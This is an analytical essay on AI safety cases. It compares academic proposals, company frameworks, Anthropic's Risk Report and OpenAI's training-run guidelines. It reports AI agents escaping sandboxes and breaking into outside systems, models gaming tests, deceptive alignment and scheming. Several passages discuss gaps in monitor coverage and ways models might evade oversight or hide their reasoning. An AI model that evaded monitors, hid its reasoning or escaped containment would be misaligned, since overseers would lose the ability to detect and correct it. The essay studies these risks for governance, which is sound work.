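*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an organisation-level case. It proposes that a developer show a regulator that its *activities* keep each kind of risk below a limit the regulator has set. Its example limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

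Such a limit covers all of a developer's models together, including any it uses only internally. But the example limits do not specify a period. A risk of 1 in 100,000 every year adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over a decade. Ten developers that each just met the limit would produce the same total in one year, so a regulator would also have to consider how many developers it regulated.

Wasil and colleagues ask for technical evidence from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. Some of this evidence also tests the developer. In one proposed experiment, testers prepare 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs, but an unknown number have been trained to disobey when nobody seems to be watching. The developer has to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone. If it fails, it should trust its tools less when they find nothing wrong with a real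 product. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research of this kind that could yet add much to a safety argument.

They also ask for evidence about the organisation's information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency. For culture, they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose teams observe how a nuclear plant works, interview staff and examine past decisions. A regulator might require a high enough score in an independent assessment of this kind.

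This proposal does not explain how a culture score and a set of test results combine to show a risk below 1 in 100,000. A high score might lead a regulator to accept weaker technical evidence, which would be a mistake for the reasons raised after the Tempe crash. Emergency response is easier to check. An assessor could ask Larkmoor to hold an unannounced drill and time how long its staff took to withdraw the coding agent and tell the government.

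### AISI's sketches

AISI's researchers and their collaborators used the general proposals to work out what particular arguments might look like. Feakins and colleagues list many of the results, including a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, a sketch of a control argument written with Redwood Research, an example case for safeguards against misuse, and a sketch based on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other.

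The template and the control sketch build directly on the families of argument in Clymer and colleagues' paper. That paper has remained influential, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites it, along with the 2025 example on misuse. However, Feakins and colleagues note that none of the AI safety case research they cite had been through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast.

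A sketch can show which claims a developer would need without showing that any real system satisfies them. Before the evidence exists, this helps researchers work out what to look for. It also makes organisational claims easy to postpone, because a hypothetical developer has no staff to interview and no past decisions to examine. AISI nevertheless said in a 2025 report that safety cases should make arguments about more than the technical system, and it listed organisations' readiness to adopt safety cases among the difficulties.

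### The BIG argument, from society down to the model

Safety engineers at York thought that work on frontier models had become detached from the settings where people would use them. Their paper, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), proposes a safety case with four layers, each containing one or more modules. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

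The top layer is an ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom to decide for themselves are fairly distributed. In a hospital, this would mean asking whether some groups of patients bear the risks of the sepsis system without benefiting from it.

The next layer covers the whole system in the setting where people use it. One hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, because this can seriously harm a patient. This layer also has to reflect how staff work. In an emergency, an intensive care nurse may give a drug before the doctor has written the prescription, so an AI system that required a prescription first could cause a dangerous delay.

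The argument below this concerns a model trained for one purpose. The researchers compared the sepsis model's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases. The model recommended a large, sudden change of dose in 35 percent of them, while clinicians made one in 3 percent. The researchers then added a penalty for large changes, gave the model information about how the dose was changing, and retrained it, after which its rate fell to 8 percent.

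This shows how a hazard in one layer can lead to a change in another. The retrained model still recommends sudden changes nearly three times as often as clinicians do, so the hospital would need a further safeguard, such as having a doctor confirm every large change. The comparison also doesn't show whether patients would do better with the model's advice.

The bottom layer covers general-purpose models. The sepsis model doesn't need it, but a hospital tool built on a large language model would. For evidence, Habli and colleagues cite the tests that the British and American safety institutes ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Jailbreaks got the model to assist with harmful requests, so a safety case for a product built on it would have needed other safeguards. Habli's team also redraws Clymer and colleagues' four families as a GSN pattern for this layer. This version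 requires the developer to define terms that the original left vague, such as what counts as a "credible" AI adviser.

None of the four layers is about the developer, though the argument covers some of the developer's work, such as how it chose training data. The argument also covers organisations that use AI, including whether a ferry company has enough crew to step in when an autonomous ship needs help. But a hospital that bought a tool from Larkmoor could complete all four layers without asking whether Larkmoor's managers would withdraw a faulty model.

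That omission matters because many customers would rely on the same bottom layer. Habli and colleagues say dangerous capabilities in a general-purpose model can be viewed as a "common cause failure", a single fault that affects many systems at once. A developer that hides bad test results could similarly undermine every customer's case. The BIG argument could cover this risk with an additional module about the developer, beneath the one about its model.

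### The criticism from safety engineering

A year later Habli joined Shaun Feakins and Phillip Morgan, also at York, in a more direct criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues had both justified these safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification works only if AI researchers also adopt those industries' methods. They think the researchers have adopted the name and the diagrams but too little of the work that should come before them.

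Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the AI papers for starting the safety argument too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument. The AI papers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because nobody has found a serious problem. This is a fair description of Clymer and colleagues' paper, which concentrates on deployment decisions, but it is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to sketch the argument during development and use it to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that discussion but consider it brief. Later in 2026, OpenAI's guidelines on training runs addressed the earlier stage more directly.

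AI developers may be unable to design for safety as fully as engineers do. The BIG paper concedes that this is perhaps one of the hardest things to achieve with frontier models, given how companies develop them. Developers can choose a model's training data but can't specify what the model will learn from it, whereas an engineer can specify the shape of a turbine blade. Safety cases for AI will therefore probably depend more on tests of the finished model than those in aviation do, and more on the honesty and skill of the people who run the tests.

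Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about risk cases. They object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was the ministry's own document with a new name and emphasis, whereas Clymer and colleagues want outsiders to write a separate case against the developer's. The ministry's decision is therefore poor evidence about whether a separate case would help. An experiment with planted faults, like the one that could test Leveson's view, would be more informative.

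Feakins and colleagues make a stronger point about how the AI papers define danger. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe. Suppose a model sometimes pursues the wrong goal. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this becomes a hazard only when somebody expects it to cost billions, and who decides. A safety engineer would record it in a *hazard log*, a running list of dangers and what the organisation is doing about each. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Larkmoor could adopt both practices now, without any advance in AI research, and they would give an assessor something to inspect.

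### Their own case study

Feakins and colleagues outline an example argument in GSN, with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

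They work through the weapons hazard in more detail. A model learns about such weapons from its training data, and the developer can't remove everything relevant from so much text. The developer therefore trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, to teach it to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains. Training on people's judgements can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that.

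This argument is clearer than a list of test results because a reader can see why each safeguard follows from the weakness of the one before. It is still an illustration rather than a case for any particular system, because its evidence comes from published research on various models. One example is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a measure of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer could not use that result for its own model without showing that the same training had the same effect there.

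The case study, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, is also about one system. They argue elsewhere that very capable models need safe organisations around them, but the case study does not develop a separate argument about the developer. It includes a risk owner but doesn't cover whether that person can refuse a launch. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable", which shows that a decision to accept a risk depends on the quality of the work behind it.

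### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | Subject of the top claim | Claims about the organisation | Who reviews | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | A deployment, including models, software and people | Security, monitoring and the response to near misses | A regulator or industry committee, with outside auditors and critics | Evidence against the case, a longer deployment or, under a strict policy, a near miss |
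| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | One AI system in a stated use | Mostly evidence about governance and incident plans | An internal team or outsider, before a board or regulator decides | A set date, a new jailbreak or a large improvement in the model |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | A developer's activities | Security, safety culture and emergency response | A regulator, with independent assessors of culture | No stated trigger |
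| Habli and colleagues, 2025 | The fair and safe use of one or more AI systems | Mostly about the organisation that uses the AI | Regulators and other people affected | New evidence, or a change to the system or its setting |
| Feakins and colleagues, 2026 | One frontier AI system | Controls throughout the system's life and an owner for the remaining risk | The risk owner accepts the risk; the role of a regulator is left open | Continuing review until retirement, with no specific trigger |

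A developer could combine several of these proposals. Larkmoor might take its top claim from Wasil and colleagues, because theirs covers the whole company, and its review rules from Buhl and colleagues. It could then add a claim about its response to near misses, and a hazard log with named owners, beneath these. Connecting the parts would be hardest, because the only proposal with a limit for the whole developer does not explain how to add up the risks of separate systems.

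The triggers for reopening a case, listed in the last column of the table, mostly concern the model, its users or its setting. None of the papers says that a developer should reopen a case after cutting its monitoring team, losing its head of safety or bringing a launch forward. Uber made a change of this kind when it halved the crews of its test cars, and a safety case with triggers only for software changes would have stayed closed. Clymer and colleagues' definition would allow for some of these changes, because staff are part of their macrosystem and losing half of them changes it. Larkmoor would do well to include such changes as triggers in its contracts between modules.

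## Company frameworks, risk reports and model reports, 2025 to 2026

While researchers debated what a safety case for an AI model should contain, lawmakers and companies settled on a looser arrangement, in which a frontier developer writes one document about how it manages severe risks in general and another about each model. Companies began doing this before any law required it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

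### What the law asks for at each level

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must write a Safety and Security Framework, which covers how it will assess and reduce severe risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model, which covers its assessment results, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

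In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording in a Model Report why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. This part of the report is close to a safety case because it contains a claim, reasons for the claim and a list of possible defeaters.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using models internally. With each new or substantially changed model, the developer must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses and summarising the assessment of catastrophic risk. Under the law, an incident is catastrophic if it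 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects staff who report dangers.

| | Document about the developer | When to revise it | Document about each model | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Safety and Security Framework | After an assessment at least once a year | Model Report | When something undermines the justification; for the most capable models, a review every six months |
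| SB 53 | Published framework | After a review at least once a year, with material changes published within 30 days | Transparency report | With each new or substantially changed model |

After the six-month review, OpenAI will not update a Model Report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. If Larkmoor halved its monitoring team and left the coding agent alone, the review could therefore end without an update. The general duty to update would still apply if somebody noticed that the cut had undermined the justification. But OpenAI's examples of events that undermine a justification are a change in the model's capabilities, a riskier use and a serious incident. Neither these examples nor the researchers' proposals include a change in staff.

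Neither set of rules requires a developer to argue that its framework is enough for all its models together. SB 53 comes closest to filling the gap left by assessing products separately, because developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. The law also makes a company's own promises enforceable, which may encourage companies to promise less.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI, one safety case review at Google DeepMind

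OpenAI now has two frameworks. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new one in May, it said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied parts of it to particular laws. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

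The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the newer framework starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. A finding that a model is safe enough under the first therefore does not support the same claim under the second. Larkmoor's teams had this problem when they tried to join two cases that defined an accident differently.

OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later get more out of it. It has also treated models as dangerous when it could not rule the danger out. For harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. A Model Report would then have to rely on a claim about OpenAI's monitoring, and the reports on its other models probably rely on the same claim.

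Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind makes safety cases a regular step in its framework. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case that covers only that system. It extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

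### Anthropic's third policy

In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, and that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

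The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the industry column, Anthropic says that a developer whose AI systems could sabotage important work should make a strong argument that they will not do so in a way that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Such an argument would be a safety case. In its own column, Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee that it will.

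Some commitments to delay remain. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Like any company, Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as it added in April (Anthropic, 2026).

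The new policy introduced two documents. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but it reports whether it has met them and tries not to lower a goal merely because it has missed it.

Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its "models and actions" on a given date. The report includes every model the public can use, and internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. For each threat, it describes the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It also assesses overall risk and lists noteworthy cases where the company departed from the practices described in the previous report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the Long-Term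 Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, normally see it afterwards.

### One claim from the top down

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Misalignment here means roughly that a model does something a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to its intended character, not counting honest mistakes. The most capable models covered were Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger one, "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally.

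The argument begins with eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it could undermine safety research, hide flaws in code that would help a later model, or copy itself out of the company. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, follows the argument through eight numbered claims. Most of them fit a simple formula:

Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

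Anthropic applies the formula to three kinds of misalignment. Two of these are "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears in so few situations that tests could miss it.

| Kind | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
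| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate estimate | Low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight routes are a sufficient list. Claim 8 is that there is low risk of anybody deliberately making a model misaligned.

Nearly everything depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If that is true, Anthropic's having seen no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false. Claim 1 is therefore a shared assumption, like Larkmoor's monitoring claim, except that most of the claims that depend on it are in the same document.

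Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which its models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they did. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test and hide those abilities. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI, similarly argues that neither tests of a model's abilities nor exercises in which auditors look for planted flaws strongly support conclusions of the form "we would have noticed".

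### Whether anyone would notice

Claim 5 contains an argument that can be quantified. For most threats inside the company, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts, many of those attempts would be monitored, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest.

One of Anthropic's AI monitors checks a quarter of the internal exchanges in which a model might take an important action through the most common coding tools. If the sampling is random and the monitor detects every sabotage attempt it checks, the chance that ten attempts in such exchanges all go undetected is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers look at about 50 of the remaining cases a week. thezvi reports that in two cases this filter also removed most of the real problems. If it removed half of them at random, the chance that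 all ten attempts went undetected would be 0.875¹⁰, or about 26 percent.

Another monitor reads more of the traffic from those tools, so the real chance may be lower. But Anthropic concedes that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. A model that limited its attempts to unmonitored work could make a hundred of them without increasing its chance of discovery. Anthropic also disclosed that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off, though its models did not name these when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses.

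Events in the summer of 2026 tested the broader idea that Anthropic would notice problems with its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because somebody had misconfigured an outside test environment. Members of Congress wrote in a letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, that by Anthropic's account the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

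Anthropic gave these incidents as its reason for raising the rating. They weaken any argument that relies on Anthropic's general ability to notice problems, but they do not show that the internal monitors failed, because the models were working in another company's test environment.

It also maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi points out that this is hard to reconcile with Claim 8, which puts the risk from deliberately misaligned models at "low". The total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Nobody has defined the difference between "very low" and "low", so it is hard to say how serious the inconsistency is. If each part had been given a number, Anthropic's reviewers would have had to resolve the inconsistency before publishing.

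### From the Risk Report to a system card

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the card, Anthropic refers readers to the August Risk Report for the change in the alignment rating, whereas in a nested case one would expect the card to support the claim about the company.

The August report rests on evidence about earlier models, so the reasoning isn't circular. But its coverage ended in July, so it can support a claim about the September models only if they are similar enough to the earlier ones. Anthropic's policy requires a separate published risk analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Someone at Anthropic decides whether a model meets that condition. If it doesn't, the company can largely carry over its earlier judgement.

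The rating has sometimes differed within a single document. The first system card for Mythos 5, in June, gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in a later section. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". The evidence had not changed, and a reader could not have worked out from it which rating was correct.

The same term can also cover different levels of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview again rated the risk "very low", but higher than for previous models. Anthropic also disclosed errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that it said would be unacceptable with more capable models.

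The table sorts the steps behind the August judgement by how Anthropic supports them.

| Step | Support | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the risk into parts | True by definition | All of it |
| Claim 1: few covert abilities | Argued, from tests | The published results, but hardly whether a model held back |
| Claims 2 and 3: known misalignment does little harm, and severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Argued, from observed behaviour and experiments | Some of it; part of the evidence comes from unpublished training and internal use |
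| Claim 4: little harm from context-dependent misalignment | Mostly asserted, from experience | Little |
| Claim 5: likely prevention | Argued, from monitoring | The coverage figures, but not the logs |
| Claim 6: somewhat likely prevention | Mostly asserted, with little confidence | Little |
| Claim 7: the list of routes is sufficient | Asserted, after an effort to think of others | Whether a route is missing |
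| Claim 8: low risk of deliberate misalignment | Argued briefly, from difficulty and lack of motive | Some of it |
| The overall rating of "low" | A judgement | Little, without a definition of "low" |

Anthropic has good reason to withhold some evidence, since a full account of its monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. Its policy requires it to disclose each redaction and to show the complete report to at least 200 employees. Still, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix from the first Risk Report, in February, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the conclusion depends on withheld material.

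### How close this comes to an organisation-level case

A Risk Report is the closest any of these developers has come to publishing an organisation-level case. It covers many models and some internal use, and treats monitoring as a safeguard the models share.

It has also revealed a failure that was not specific to one model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the company had no biological weapons filters on its contractors' exchanges with its models. Anthropic itself disclosed this defeater in the August report and downgraded a February verdict as a result. The safety arguments for its models shared the assumption that the filters were on, and a system card, which covers one model at its release, could easily miss such a gap.

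The report's conclusion does not show that the company is safe enough, because such a report can support going ahead at any level of risk. Under its policy, Anthropic judges whether the benefits justify the risks, and it may take into account the risks that other developers would impose anyway. It could therefore conclude that the absolute risk was high and still go ahead, as long as the board and the trust approved. That may be a reasonable way to make a decision, and Anthropic promises to say plainly if it does this.

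The report also doesn't cover everything Anthropic does. Its three main threats are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. thezvi finds it odd to leave out cyberattacks, particularly since cybersecurity incidents raised the misalignment rating. The report can also omit an internal model with ordinary risks.

The report contains even less about whether the managers who approve it would act on bad news. The policy includes some relevant measures, such as named approvers and routes for reporting breaches, but an organisation-level case would need evidence that they work. The argument is also uneven in quality. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

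OpenAI's documents are further from an organisation-level case. Its Model Reports may contain stronger arguments about individual models, but the company has published no assessment that combines them.

### Flexible policies and arguments that can fail

Anthropic now prefers to specify what a developer should argue but not how to argue it, partly because of its experience. Under its first policy, it had to run a full set of tests every three months, which led teams to test often instead of improving the tests. It once finished a set three days late because staff were still working out how to bring out more of a model's abilities. It also found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

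The company acknowledges that this creates a problem, because developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. It thinks that the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and that governments could eventually require this.

Critics reply that a developer under commercial pressure will nearly always find an argument for continuing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The original idea was an if-then commitment, made before anybody knew which model would trigger it. He now expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below it.

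The threshold for automated research shows why this is hard to settle. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are dramatically speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing, because other obstacles might keep cancelling out the gain. This is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it also made the threshold harder to cross while Anthropic was using its models for more and more of its research.

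The developers have good reason not to fix the tests in advance, but less reason not to commit to what happens when an argument fails. Anthropic could change its monitoring methods every month and still state what result would make it abandon Claim 5. For example, outsiders could plant 100 harmless imitations of sabotage in its internal traffic each quarter, without telling the monitoring team. If fewer than 80 reached a human reviewer within a week, Anthropic would withdraw the claim, publish a new rating and restrict Model 2 to closely supervised work until a later test went better.

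Such a rule would only stop Anthropic from calling the risk "low" based on a claim that had just failed. It would not require the company to stop developing AI while its competitors continued, which was Anthropic's main objection to the old pledge.

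## Safety cases for training runs after the Hugging Face breach, July to December 2026

Developers' frameworks mostly concern models that the public or the developers' own staff will use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on these models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI did not intend to release the models, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

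A safety case for release would therefore have come too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at its "Critical" level. The newer framework, from May, covered OpenAI's released models but only some internal deployment. A model being tested inside the company could fall outside both. Buhl and colleagues had already written in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to deploy.

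A safety case that examined only the model and its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, could also have missed the danger. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the agents exploited weaknesses in research infrastructure shared by different activities. Each team using it could easily assume that somebody else had secured it.

Some of the failures were organisational. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). When the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared service, staff investigated and locked the service down without understanding the full scale of the activity. OpenAI later admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition, points out that employees made safety decisions at every step, including how to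 supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing after a partial fix. A safety case for the test would have needed claims about those decisions.

In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and assessed individual research jobs before letting them resume. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence. Making the run wait for evidence is close to how a safety case should work.

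### What the case for a training run must cover

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases for training runs. Their main rule, as 卜 describes it in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, is that a team must document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before starting or continuing it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*) and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

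The document must cover three safeguards. The first is *alignment training*, which here means ensuring that the run does not teach bad behaviour. If a model can pass a coding task by editing the test, the training will reward it for editing tests. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to search the tasks for such flaws, and wants to penalise models that exploit them. It also wants to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it.

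*Containment* covers the sandbox and the infrastructure that hosts it. Red teams use partly trained versions of the model to attack both, along with every service the model could reach during training. These attacks must continue throughout the run, because the model becomes more skilful and may escape a sandbox that held it earlier. The company must also store records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

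The third safeguard is *monitoring*. The monitors should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, and a priority alert should go to somebody on call. If nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Larkmoor promised that staff would read every serious alert within an hour, but the coding agent would have kept running if they missed that deadline.

A second escape had already tested these safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The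 escape was therefore good evidence for the claim about monitoring but a defeater for the claim about containment. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face, though Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation.

In these layered monitors, lightweight detectors screen the activity first, and a random 5 percent of whatever they pass goes on to a closer check. If the detectors missed a new kind of misbehaviour completely and actions were sampled independently, the chance that at least one such action reached the closer check would be about 23 percent for five actions and 92 percent for 50. The sampling therefore protects much better against a long campaign than against a theft that takes five steps.

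### Dissent, vetoes and pauses

After the team writes its case, another team member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to reply. The dissent is a small, internal version of the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, and it addresses part of Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. But the dissenter works for the same company and may want to keep their job. Around the time of the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It said this was for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

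The case then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the research lead or a vice president, any of whom can veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

Both arrangements have weaknesses. The research leader who answers for a run may also be one of its three reviewers, which would leave only two vetoes with other people. A performance review gives leaders a reason to prevent incidents, but also to hope that borderline events are not counted as incidents. Larkmoor could reduce the second problem by having someone outside the training team classify incidents.

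The guidelines also let internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, see the case, and give auditors enough access to check whether its claims are true. The committee already had the power to delay a release, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported, but that power would not have helped with a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The guidelines let the committee see the case for a run but give the vetoes to managers. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

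If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could undermine a case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once. It must also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone. Developers use models to write training data and grade other models, so one run's failure can undermine another run that shares no computers with it. Larkmoor's list of shared claims would reveal this connection only if it also recorded which models had helped train which others.

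### Which claims belong to the company

Suppose Larkmoor wants to spend six weeks training a new model for its coding agent. The system-level case might claim that the run has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident before it ends. The table shows what Larkmoor would need to support that claim under rules like OpenAI's.

| Claim | Level | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
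| The tasks do not reward the model for breaking rules | Training run | New tasks, or signs that the model is exploiting old ones |
| The model cannot leave its sandbox | Training run for the model's skill, organisation for the shared infrastructure | A more capable version of the model, or a new security flaw |
| Monitors will notice an escape in time | Organisation | A new way to avoid detection, or cuts to the monitoring team |
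| Staff can stop the run in time | Organisation | A slow or failed drill |
| Senior reviewers would refuse a bad case | Organisation | Evidence that one of them approved a case unread |

Only the first claim is entirely about the run. If Larkmoor has ten runs in progress, it can argue for the organisation-level claims once and use them in all ten safety cases. The monitoring claim then becomes a shared assumption of all ten.

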